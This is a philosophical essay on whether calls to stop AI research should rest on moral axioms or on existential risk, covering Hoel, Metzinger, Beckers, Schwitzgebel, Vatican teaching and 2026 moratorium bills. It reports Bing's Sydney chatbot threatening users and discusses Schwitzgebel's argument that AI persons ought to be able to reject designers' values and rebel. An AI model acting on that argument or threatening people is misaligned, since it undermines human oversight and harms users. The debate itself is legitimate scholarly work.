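# Moral axioms or existential risk as the ground for stopping AI research

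## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

People who want to stop research on artificial intelligence (AI) have different reasons. Some hold that building certain machines is wrong in itself, because it would create artificial minds or because it offends human dignity. Others want to stop because advanced AI might kill everyone, and don't claim that building it is wrong in itself. Both camps usually ask for the same halt, so the difference between them is easy to miss.

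Suppose engineers have designed a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Nobody disputes their proof that it is safe, and it would make every person on Earth better off. Someone who objected only to the danger would have no reason left to forbid it, but someone who thinks it wrong to make a mind at all might still want it forbidden, even while granting all the benefits.

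For this question, a proof that AI is safe must rule out both extinction and humans losing their say over the future, because someone who fears the second would otherwise still have a danger to point to. Real objections seldom extend to AI that is safe in this sense. OpenAI comes close in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 that proposes limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people, even if it is "perfectly aligned" (reliably pursues what people want of it). But OpenAI's reason is that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, and it would let the limits change as confidence in safety techniques grows, so little of the objection seems to remain if control is shown to be secure.

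### The terms

A *stop* is any halt to AI research or to a class of it. A *pause* is a short stop. For example, Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. A *moratorium* lasts until someone meets stated conditions, as when a city allows no new wells until it has surveyed the groundwater. A *ban* is open-ended, like the international prohibition on biological weapons. Politicians use the three words loosely, and a bill that its sponsors call a pause may well be a moratorium.

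The *ground* for a stop is the premise an advocate uses to argue for it. "It will probably kill us" and "nobody may build a mind" are different grounds that could support the same law.

A *moral axiom* is a moral premise that its holder treats as basic. It does not rest on a forecast of consequences, so it does not lapse when the forecast changes. Someone who holds that nobody may own another human being would still oppose slavery if a study found that slaves were well fed. *Human dignity* here means a worth that every human being has equally and that nobody may trade against benefits. It is why a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. *Consequence insensitivity*, which the case of the safe superintelligence tests for, is the corresponding habit of keeping a moral objection to something even if it proved safe and beneficial. For example, someone might still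 oppose cloning children after learning that every clone would be healthy.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid impact could cause extinction, while a permanent world tyranny would drastically reduce humanity's prospects even though most people would survive. The *risk argument* is that AI research should stop because it may cause one of these outcomes.

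*Expected value* is the usual tool for judging how large such a risk must be before it outweighs the good that AI might do. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

In an invented example, a project has a 90 per cent chance of a gain worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of a loss worth 1,000. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so anyone who decides by expected value would reject it. If the chance of the loss falls to 5 per cent, the expected value becomes 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = +45, and the same person would go ahead. This reversal is a large part of what worries people who want a moral axiom, because a demand to stop AI research that depends on a forecast can become a demand to continue it when the forecast improves.

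*Consequentialism* is the view that only outcomes make acts and policies right or wrong. A consequentialist would break a promise if doing so made the world better, counting every effect. *Non-consequentialist* views hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome, such as convicting an innocent man to calm a riot. *Contractualism*, one such view, holds that an act is wrong if no principle permitting it could be justified to each person affected. If a factory exposes a village to a deadly gas so that millions can buy slightly cheaper shoes, a contractualist would say the owner cannot justify this to a villager by adding up the buyers' savings.

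People who care about outcomes also disagree over whose outcomes count. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter only insofar as they are better or worse for particular people, which here means people now alive. Extinction would then be terrible because some eight billion people would lose their lives. On an *impersonal view*, the total value in the world matters, whoever enjoys it, so extinction would also be bad because it would prevent every life that might have followed.

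A premise is a moral axiom, in the sense used here, if no forecast could overturn it. Both consequentialists and non-consequentialists can object to AI research because of its risks or for other reasons. For example, a non-consequentialist can object to the danger because nobody asked the people who would bear it. A consequentialist can object to creating artificial minds because they might suffer, but this objection is not a moral axiom, since it depends on a forecast about the machines' welfare and would lapse if they turned out to be content.

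### Three questions that run together

Much of the argument over grounds for stopping AI research goes wrong because people answer one question with evidence about another. Whether a ground is true is a question for philosophy or forecasting, depending on the ground. Whether it supports a stop is a question of logic, answered by assuming the ground is true and checking whether a stop follows. Surveys and elections show whether it wins public support.

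A moral axiom or a claim about existential risk can be true without justifying a stop to AI research. Suppose it is wrong to create a conscious machine. In a comment on the essay that opened the modern debate, published in neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, a reader named Ted Wade remarked that, as far as anyone knows, intelligence and consciousness do not require each other. If he is right, an axiom against artificial consciousness might not rule out a superintelligence that isn't conscious. The risk argument has a similar gap, because even if AI carries some chance of extinction, going without it may too, for instance if AI would have helped to contain an engineered plague.

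An argument's popularity is also separate from its truth. Someone who backs a halt to new data centres because their electricity bill has doubled is a real supporter whose vote counts, but their support isn't evidence about the odds of extinction. If talk of extinction bores voters, that isn't evidence about the odds either.

### From Butler to Hoel

Calls to stop the development of machines are older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied the new theory of evolution to machines, predicted that they would one day rule over humans, and urged his readers to destroy them all immediately for the good of their species. It is hard to say how seriously he meant it, but his argument rests on both that prediction and an appeal to side with one's own species.

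Butler returned to the idea in his satire *Erewhon* (1872). Plough's *Maniacal Visions* traces the name of the Butlerian Jihad to that book. The Jihad is the war against thinking machines in the distant past of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), and Harper's *The Gods of Logic* (2024) describes it as a crusade against sentient technology that lasted almost a hundred years. The survivors kept a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The commandment doesn't mention danger, so an inventor could not defend a thinking machine by showing that it was harmless. The rule did arise from harm, since the machines had set out to replace humanity. But people can learn a rule from a disaster and then hold it without conditions, which is roughly what has happened in the novel. That makes the commandment a clear example of a moral axiom against AI.

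Hoel took up the name of the jihad in a June 2021 essay. It argued that stopping research on *strong AI*, his term for AI with general, human-like intelligence as opposed to narrow tools such as a chess program, needs a moral premise because forecasts of danger cannot justify it. The essay made the choice of ground an explicit question, but readers did not always keep the grounds apart. In the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, Geoffrey Miller called the essay excellent but argued from risks and benefits instead. He wrote that whatever good AI can do "will still be there" in a hundred or a thousand years, so halting research for a few centuries would lower the risk without losing any of the benefits. His argument also relies on an impersonal view, because the people now alive would be dead before the benefits came.

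### The dispute in late 2026

Two documents from 2026 show how the grounds appear in politics. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. The signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They do not call for a stop, since the tools are for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Their reasons are forecasts. They hope for a dramatically better future, which they call possible but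 not guaranteed, and they report that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research itself, with effects on the speed of progress that are hard to predict. If automated research turned out to be slow and manageable, the signatories would have no further reason to want the tools.

The other document is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in the US Senate on 25 March. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, the large computing sites where companies train and run their models. Sanders's office presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In the bill's opening findings, however, Sanders lists ten statements and plans of prominent people in technology and business, six of which are about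 jobs. Only one, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, estimates the chance of extinction, at "10 to 20 percent". Sanders also cites earlier calls for a halt, including the 2025 statement against superintelligence.

The conditions for lifting the moratorium are as mixed as the findings. Congress would first have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the gains with workers, protect household electricity bills and the climate, give affected communities a veto over each site, forbid subsidies and secure union jobs. Proof that a superintelligence was safe would help meet only the first of these conditions, so the moratorium would continue for reasons unrelated to whether making minds is wrong. Once Congress had met every condition and ended the moratorium, construction could resume whatever anyone thought about artificial minds, so the bill does not rest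 on a moral axiom against AI.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on 24 June. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists "long-term economic and social stability" among the things to protect, where Sanders's release had listed "the future of humanity". The "moral obligation" she mentions there is Congress's obligation to shield people from harm, so it would not hold if there were no harm.

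The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and the House version had 20 Democratic co-sponsors by early November, according to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a column hostile to the idea. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Two weeks later, House members and members-elect again urged passage at the Capitol, where Representative Chellie Pingree spoke of energy prices, a strained grid, and dirty air and water, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley also wants a data-centre moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). If the bill is still pending when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

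A newer bill goes further and is more explicit about its ground. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to halt other advanced AI development until a federal regulator has rules in place. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives the aim as keeping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill gave similar reasons. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Los Angeles Times quoted a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course. Yet the definition in the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of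 tasks, whether or not anyone can control it, so the bill would ban even a superintelligence that everybody agreed was safe. The sponsors justify the ban by a danger but make it unconditional, as a moral axiom would, and it isn't obvious that the danger can justify a ban with no exception for safe systems.

The calls continued through the end of the year. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, head of AI at Meta, wrote in a post that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Of these figures, Wang perhaps came closest to an objection that would still hold if AI were proven safe, though he did not say whether a safe handover would also be wrong. When Amodei proposed a law to slow AI down, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*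 (2026). Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026) reports that on 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency that threatened the economy, society and the future of humanity.

On what the demand for a stop should rest, its advocates hold one of four positions:

- A stop needs a moral axiom, because a demand that rests on a forecast falls when the forecast changes.
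- The danger of extinction is reason enough, and a disputed moral premise only gives people something more to reject.
- The wrong lies in exposing people to a grave risk that they never agreed to bear, even if the gamble might pay off.
- Advocates should press a single demand on several grounds at once and need not settle which of them is the true one.

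## The case for a moral axiom

Hoel's essay of 30 June 2021, "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI", starts from the weakness of forecasts. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, he called a utopia with excellent hospitals, automated farms and unlimited leisure just as arguable as a future in which robots hunt us to extinction. If someone demands a ban to prevent extinction, opponents will reply that the ban would also prevent the utopia, and nobody can yet show which future is coming.

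Hoel also thought that many people who warn about AI are drawn to it. One reader agreed that many doomsayers are "really lovers of AI and nerds at heart". Someone who badly wants an AI utopia will probably want to resume work as soon as the risk looks manageable, so their support for a ban may not last. This description fits the company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 and hoped for a dramatically better future. But their hopes don't affect whether their forecasts are right.

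For these reasons Hoel wanted a ban to rest on the claim that strong AI is wrong in itself. His subtitle proposed treating AI research "like human-animal hybrids". People who find such hybrids abhorrent usually object before considering how likely one is to escape or how many patients its organs might save. In passages quoted by other readers, Hoel called strong AI an "abomination", not an evolved being, and "immoral in and of itself", partly because its owners could do little with it except keep "robotic slaves". He also worried about the "monsters" that engineers would create on the way to a working mind, but he thought the wrongness of the finished product mattered far more.

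Hoel seems to have meant this unconditionally, so a proof of safety would probably not have satisfied him. When a reader wrote that AI would lead to an "abominable world" whether or not it was aligned, Hoel replied that this was "pretty much exactly how I feel".

His practical proposal, which Jetse de Vries quotes in *A Proposal to ban AI research as “A Sound of Thunder”* (2021), would require companies to prove that a system cannot pass certain general tests, that it is "specialised in some fundamental way", and that it is "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are". A chess program should meet these conditions easily. The general-purpose language models that companies now sell would fail the specialisation requirement, whether or not they are conscious.

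### Whether forecasts are as weak as Hoel says

The argument from utopia proves less than Hoel needs. Extinction may be much worse than utopia would be good, even if the two are equally likely. If utopia has a value of 100 and extinction a value of −1,000, the expected value of going ahead at even odds is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, so a forecaster who gave both outcomes the same chance could still demand a ban. To answer this objection, Hoel would have to say either that utopia would be about as good as extinction would be bad, or that the future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to put numbers on it. The second reply is more plausible, but it is an equally strong objection to forecasts of utopia.

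Hoel's precedents also fit his argument poorly. When a reader despaired of the Cold War's record, he pointed to nuclear disarmament and the ban on biological weapons, and said he thought the same could work for AI. States limited those weapons largely because they were dangerous, which suggests that danger can sometimes support a ban. Hoel could answer that nobody expected nuclear warheads to bring about a utopia, so limiting them did not require giving one up.

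### An earlier axiom from computer science

The idea that some uses of computers are wrong however well they work is much older than Hoel's essay. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can.

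Weizenbaum thought it obscene to put a computer in a role that calls for respect, understanding and love between people, such as a therapist's. This objection is a moral axiom, since it would hold even if every patient recovered. He also opposed projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, such as automatic speech recognition, which he feared governments would use to listen in on conversations. That objection depends on a forecast, so better foresight could answer it.

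His axiom would not justify the stop that Hoel wants, though. It only forbids giving machines certain roles, such as therapist, so a laboratory could develop a superintelligence without breaking it as long as nobody gave the machine one of those roles.

### Whether Hoel kept the axiom

In spring 2022, Hoel stated an axiom more openly than before in *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*. The essay discusses longtermism, the view that the lives of future people count morally, which he finds broadly convincing. But he thinks we can assign moral worth to a future only if we would recognise it as human, and he calls this "an axiomatic moral principle in its own right". His rough test is whether people in that future could still appreciate Shakespeare. He would accept people who had eliminated disease or even death, but he rejects a race of genetically designed superiors and a merger of all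 minds into one, so his principle covers much more than AI.

His comments there about AI change his 2021 objection. Hoel argues that intelligence and consciousness are separable, so engineers may well build a superintelligence that experiences nothing. He calls such machines "abominations" and says that anyone who cares about an ethical future should work to prevent them. In 2021 a developer could have met one of his conditions by proving that a machine wasn't conscious in the human way. By 2022 the same proof would have counted against the machine. The two positions are consistent only if he objects to general machine intelligence whether or not it is conscious. He had suggested this in his reply to Ted Wade, saying that one can make a strong moral case against both intelligence with consciousness and "intelligence alone". If he is right, an unconscious superintelligence is no longer an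 exception to the axiom.

By early 2023 Hoel was mostly arguing from danger. Microsoft had just released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and threatened some users. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *I am Bing, and I am evil*, Hoel recalled that about nine human species were alive 300,000 years ago and that ours is the only one left, probably because we killed the others. He wrote that "corporations don't get to decide if we have competitors as a species", because such competitors bring "huge unknown risks". This is a risk argument, and it would no longer hold if the competitors proved harmless. He still invoked the Butlerian Jihad, but now as inspiration for making people aware of a threat.

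Later that month, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, he wrote that whether AI models are conscious is "irrelevant to concerns over AI safety". He asked for slower research at the big technology companies and for laws that make them responsible for what their models produce. To readers who worried that Sydney might be suffering, he suggested slowing development until someone could establish what we owe such systems, an end condition that the 2021 ban lacked.

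On the podcast EconTalk (2023), Hoel said that chess programs and self-driving cars pose no threat, but that machines with general intelligence might make humans inconsequential or have no place for us in their plans. He compared humans to wild animals, which people may like and still "build a parking lot over" (Economist Writing Every Day, *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel*). He also said that the public should have a say before companies build such machines, even if everything might work out. This objection is about who decides, so it would stand even if the outcome were good, but would no longer apply if the public agreed.

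Hoel did not withdraw the axiom in either of the February essays, and in both he pressed the question of whether the models might be sentient, even if the chance was only 1 per cent. But he had stopped basing his demands on the axiom. In the Bing essay he wrote that artificial general intelligence, which is close to what he had called strong AI, was already here in an "extremely beta form". If making such a thing is wrong in itself, the companies should have shut their models down and built no more. Hoel did sign a petition to unplug Bing, but the complaint he quoted with approval was that it was acting erratically. His wider programme was slower research and legal liability, which falls short of what the axiom would require.

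The change probably came about because the evidence had improved. In 2021 the evidence of danger was mostly thought experiments, but two years later Hoel could quote threats that a commercial product had made to people. If so, his claim that forecasts cannot justify a ban may have been partly a judgement about the forecasts available in 2021.

### Benefits on the other side

In his reply to the 2021 essay, De Vries agrees that we shouldn't create abominations but thinks that other considerations, such as the good that AI might do, can override this. His main example is road deaths, which he puts at 1.35 million for 2016. If self-driving cars prevented only a tenth of them, they would save 135,000 lives a year, and he thinks we should seriously consider accepting some abominations to achieve that. He adds that a ban would prevent the good lives of later, healthier AIs. He argues that we accept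 miscarriages and terminally ill children in order to continue the species, and could accept some failures among the first artificial minds in the same way.

De Vries includes the example of a self-driving car, although it is a specialised system of the kind that Hoel would allow, because a conscious mind might arise in a neural network by accident. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and engineers often cannot explain how a neural network reaches its answers. On this reasoning, the only way to be sure of not creating a conscious mind is to ban all AI research, including research on cars.

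Testing also comes too late, because a developer has to build a machine to find out whether it is conscious. If it is, the developer must either destroy it or keep it. De Vries adds that efforts to make AI accountable may work against the ban. He cites the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who proposes giving machines the ability to report on their internal states so that people can question them about their decisions. De Vries notes that this ability is one of the main functions of consciousness.

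These objections seriously weaken Hoel's condition about consciousness, but they do less damage to his condition about specialisation. A developer can check whether a system is becoming general by periodically testing it during training on tasks outside its specialty, and can stop training when it starts to succeed. If the axiom forbids general machine intelligence whether or not it is conscious, as Hoel's 2022 essay implies, then regulators don't need a test for consciousness. Hoel would still have to explain why it is wrong to build a machine that feels nothing and so cannot be harmed.

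The road deaths also raise a problem about how firm an axiom can be. Someone who holds one accepts de Vries's arithmetic but denies that it settles the matter. A surgeon who won't kill one patient to save five won't do it to save six either. But many people who agree with the surgeon would make an exception to save a million. They hold what philosophers call a threshold view, on which a prohibition gives way when enough is at stake. If the axiom against AI has a threshold, its defenders must forecast whether the benefits of AI will reach it, which is the kind of argument Hoel wanted to avoid. If it has no threshold, they must be willing to say that no number of lives saved would justify an exception. Hoel's strategy therefore lets supporters defend a ban without forecasts only if they are willing to treat the axiom as absolute, and I suspect few of them are.

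De Vries's last objection is that some countries, such as North Korea, would never sign a treaty against strong AI and would build it themselves. This is a problem for any ban, but less so for one that rests on a moral axiom. If others will build the machine anyway, someone who objects only to the danger may decide that abstaining achieves nothing. Someone who thinks it wrong to make a mind still has a reason to abstain, even though abstaining would not make anyone safer, just as an opponent of slavery has a reason to free their own slaves while the neighbours keep theirs.

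### Choosing an axiom because a campaign needs one

Hoel's argument is odd because it starts from the need for a ban and works back to a premise that would support one. A premise's usefulness is no evidence that it is true. Suppose residents oppose a casino because of the traffic, and the developer agrees to build a bypass. If the residents then announce that gambling is a sin, their neighbours will reasonably wonder whether they believed that before the developer agreed.

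An axiom adopted for its usefulness is also unstable. Someone who adopts the axiom against AI to prevent extinction would lose their reason to keep it once they had proof that a superintelligence was safe. Their position is the risk argument stated in moral language, so it was never a moral axiom in the sense used here.

One reply is that needing a premise can prompt someone to look for it without being their reason for believing it. A lawyer may look for an alibi because the client needs one, and the alibi may still be true. Hoel probably believes his axiom for reasons other than needing it. He asserted outright that strong AI is immoral and gave reasons, and a year later he defended a related principle in an essay that was as much about genetic engineering and linked brains as about AI. The objection applies better to people who adopt the axiom because it seems likely to work.

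But Hoel's later writing on tactics makes his sincerity easier to doubt. In the Bing essay, he listed the controversy over AI models' political opinions among the "loose strings upon which to pull" and welcomed it because it "creates more outrage and possible oversight". He then said the same of questions about sentience. He may well be sincere about those questions, since he did his doctorate on the neuroscience of consciousness and says that even he is uncomfortable with how Microsoft uses Sydney. Still, because he lists them as useful controversies, readers can't easily tell whether he raises them out of concern or as a tactic.

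Another reply is that people often have good practical reasons to follow a rule without exceptions. A recovering alcoholic may refuse every drink, even one that would do no harm, because he relapsed before when he decided glass by glass. Advocates could likewise want a ban with no exception for safe systems because companies would constantly claim the exception and regulators could not check the claims. This is perhaps the best defence of the bill by Sanders and Casar, which would ban superintelligence whether or not anyone can control it. Such a rule would rest on a forecast about how companies and regulators behave rather than on a moral axiom, but it would be almost as firm, which weakens Hoel's claim that a ban needs a moral premise.

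Even a sincere axiom may be hard to spread before anything has gone wrong. A commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that people in *Dune* adopted the commandment against thinking machines only after a long war. The commenter expected that we too would wait until the dangers were known with high confidence. In Plough's account of the war, the machines set out to replace humanity. According to Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI*, people rebelled because dependence on machines had produced a ruling class of technocrats, and they feared those who controlled the AI more than the AI itself. In both accounts experience came before the rule, but if Popular Science is right, living under a few very powerful companies might be enough to make people adopt the axiom, without a war of extermination.

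Human-animal hybrids are a better precedent for Hoel's argument, because people objected to them without waiting for a disaster. But that revulsion was already common without a campaigner having to propose it. It's much less clear that most people feel the same about strong AI. The commenter who raised the war in *Dune* said he had "never imagined a moral stance" on the subject until he read Hoel, though he agreed that society might be able to support one.

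## Three candidate axioms: artificial minds, human dignity, loyalty to humankind

When Hoel called strong AI an "abomination", he did not specify what was wrong with it. Someone who shares his reaction may be worried about the machine, which might suffer or live as a slave. Others think that AI degrades human beings, or expect it to replace them. These objections start from different premises, and someone who holds one may have good reason to reject another.

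### Artificial minds

Some philosophers oppose creating artificial minds because those minds might suffer. Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, called in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a worldwide moratorium on *synthetic phenomenology*, the attempt to give machines conscious experience. The moratorium would last until 2050 and ban all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He had already put the idea to politicians in *Should we fear* (2018), where he asked them to learn the difference between artificial intelligence and artificial consciousness.

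Metzinger's argument starts from the premise that nobody should risk increasing the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines might increase it dramatically and irrevocably. About 108 billion humans have ever lived, and he thinks that self-conscious machines could one day far outnumber us, though there may be none for centuries. Since we have no good theory of consciousness or of suffering, nobody can calculate the risk, and he holds that running an incalculable risk of this size is unethical. He concludes that the research should stop while scientists and philosophers work out what suffering is.

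Metzinger also argues that a machine could suffer only if it had conscious experience and a conscious model of itself, so that it felt the pain as its own. It would also need to have states that it wanted to escape and be unable to recognise its self-model as only a model. An engineer who reliably blocked any one of these conditions would prevent the suffering, even in a conscious machine. Metzinger's demand therefore depends on a forecast, as the argument from extinction does, though here the potential victims are the machines. He accepts this, since he would lift the moratorium before 2050 if research justified it and extend it if research did not.

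*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) is one of the few direct replies to Metzinger. It rejects his argument as a category error, meaning that it applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what colour a number is. But Metzinger claims only that nobody knows whether machines will ever suffer. To refute him, a critic would have to show that machine suffering is impossible, which is hard to do without a theory of consciousness, and nobody has one.

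It is less clear how much research Metzinger's moratorium would stop. His examples of worrying work are projects that combine neuroscience with AI to develop machine consciousness, and banning those would not affect most AI companies. But if nobody knows what produces consciousness, a company that trains a very large neural network may be running the same risk, and doing so knowingly if it is aware of his argument. He also admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

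In *AAAI*, the philosopher Sander Beckers tries to show that many AI researchers' own beliefs already commit them to a ban. People who expect superintelligence think that machines can become far more intelligent than humans. Beckers argues that if machines can also suffer, there is no reason to think that intelligence is the only human mental property that can grow in this way. A machine might then "supersuffer", far beyond anything a human can feel. He borrows an example from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which visitors to an attraction electrocute a conscious hologram of a murderer and take home a keychain that holds a copy of him in permanent agony. Laws could forbid such attractions, but a software bug might cause the same suffering in billions of machines before anyone noticed.

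Beckers adds only what he calls a minimal utilitarian outlook, which holds that some of what matters morally can be measured and that, other things being equal, we should bring about more good and less bad. He then considers three reasons for taking the risk anyway. One is that anything humanity does might lead to terrible suffering. He answers that we can be certain of avoiding artificial supersuffering if we never try to build a conscious AI, but could be certain of avoiding extreme human suffering only by going extinct.

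Another reason is that AI might instead feel enormous pleasure. Beckers replies that causing suffering deserves more blame than causing an equal amount of pleasure deserves praise. Most people would refuse to press a button that was as likely to break one stranger's leg as to heal another's. The last reason is the benefit to humans. He thinks supersuffering would far outweigh it if we count a machine's pain equally with our own.

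The reply about pleasure is weaker than it looks. Suppose that causing suffering is twice as blameworthy as causing equal pleasure is praiseworthy, which fits Beckers's principle. If a conscious AI has a 10 per cent chance of suffering by an amount X and a 30 per cent chance of feeling pleasure of the same amount, the two sides compare as follows:

expected blame = 0.1 × 2X = 0.2X

expected praise = 0.3 × X = 0.3X

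On these invented figures, building the AI is the better choice. Beckers could reject this result by holding that some suffering is so intense that no pleasure could make up for it, a view he mentions but doesn't adopt. Otherwise he needs an estimate of the odds, so his argument also depends on a forecast. He says that his conclusion could be retracted if someone found a method certain to avoid supersuffering.

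### Happy servants

A machine that was certain never to suffer would satisfy both Metzinger and Beckers, but it might not satisfy Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), he discusses Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an artificial companion with humanlike intelligence and feelings, whose makers designed her to want nothing more than to serve the child who owns her. She ends up in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Schwitzgebel calls her creation an "ethical atrocity" because her makers built a slave who could not want to be free.

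He calls an AI *safe* if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and *aligned* if its goals match human goals. An AI *person* is one with moral standing like a human's, whatever it is that gives humans theirs. His argument runs:

1. A safe and aligned AI cannot reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do so.
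3. Therefore no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

The second premise rests on the value of self-respect. Schwitzgebel asks readers to imagine that Klara comes to recognise her own worth while as little else as possible changes, and expects them to agree that this makes the world better. He admits that this won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the intuition. He also argues that, since we ought to recognise the worth of every other person, it would be odd to make an exception for ourselves.

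Schwitzgebel concedes that a world full of delighted AI servants would probably look good to a classical utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and suffering. He tells readers to change their ethical theory if it implies that such a world is good. This makes his objection a much clearer moral axiom than Metzinger's or Beckers's, since no discovery about the servants' happiness could overturn it.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends AI servants by comparing them to employees. He argues that if a person can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, engineers could design a machine that would make the same choice. Schwitzgebel answers with the example of Cam, a custodian at his university who likes his work and spends his weekends riding his motorcycle through the desert. Cam serves others without putting their interests above his own, and a robot like him would quit if conditions became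 bad enough. A fully aligned robot would give up its motorcycle because somebody else wanted it. A soldier may admirably die to save a child, but a fully aligned machine would also die to spare someone a 5 per cent risk of death.

Another objection is that Klara is glad to exist, and would not exist if her makers had not wanted a servant. Schwitzgebel compares her makers to parents who decide to have a child, give it a happy life, and painlessly kill it at nine. The child might also prefer this life to none, yet the parents clearly act wrongly. But surely it is the killing that shocks people, and nothing in Klara's design requires anyone to kill her. A closer case would be parents who made sure their daughter grew up wanting only to serve them. Most people would probably still object, though perhaps less strongly, and Schwitzgebel allows that creating happy slaves may be a smaller wrong than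 those in his examples.

Schwitzgebel's axiom would allow a company to build AI persons if it gave them self-respect and the freedom to rebel. It justifies a stop only if one adds that free and powerful AI persons would be too dangerous to build. He shares that worry and thinks an unaligned superintelligence might cause human extinction. It would then be wrong to build a safe AI person and reckless to build an unsafe one, so nobody should build any. Only the objection to safe AI persons rests on an axiom, since the objection to unsafe ones is the familiar argument from danger.

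He also sees no reason not to build a single safe, humanlike superintelligence if all humanity were at risk and nothing else could save it. The axiom therefore has an exception, and governments would have to forecast whether a given emergency met its threshold.

Schwitzgebel's axiom might stop a good deal of research, because it would forbid companies to make an AI safe and aligned unless they know that it lacks humanlike moral standing. He doesn't expect anyone to settle what gives a being that standing, or how to detect it, within twenty years, and he calls even a century optimistic. If regulators applied his rule strictly, companies could build safe systems only where nobody seriously suspected that the system had a mind. For more advanced systems, they would have to choose between possibly enslaving a being with humanlike moral standing and building an AI that might rebel.

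If AI is never conscious, it never suffers, so the suffering that Metzinger and Beckers want to prevent would not occur. Schwitzgebel would have no objection either if consciousness is necessary for humanlike moral standing and we know that the machine isn't conscious. Only Hoel's claim that general machine intelligence is wrong even without consciousness would still apply. But people might not know that AI will never be conscious, and Metzinger's moratorium could then be extended repeatedly to protect minds that never existed.

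### Human dignity

Pope Leo XIV does not share this uncertainty. He told a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that machines are tools, not persons, and that AI systems have no experiences, bodies, joy or pain (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He therefore opposes giving them rights or legal personality, which he thinks would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront a faceless entity. He is concerned about what AI may do to human dignity.

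An argument for stopping AI research based on human dignity would have to show that the research violates dignity in a way that better rules about using AI could not prevent. Catholic teaching accepts human dignity as a premise and applies it to many uses of AI, but it doesn't make that claim about AI research.

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence, sets out the Vatican's position. The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education issued it in January 2025 under Pope Francis. The note describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. On this account, human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a capacity for truth and love, whereas AI only performs tasks. The note treats technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God, so it could hardly condemn AI research as such. It does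 condemn some uses of AI, above all weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. It also treats the fear that AI might threaten humanity's survival as serious, but responds by calling for responsibility and oversight.

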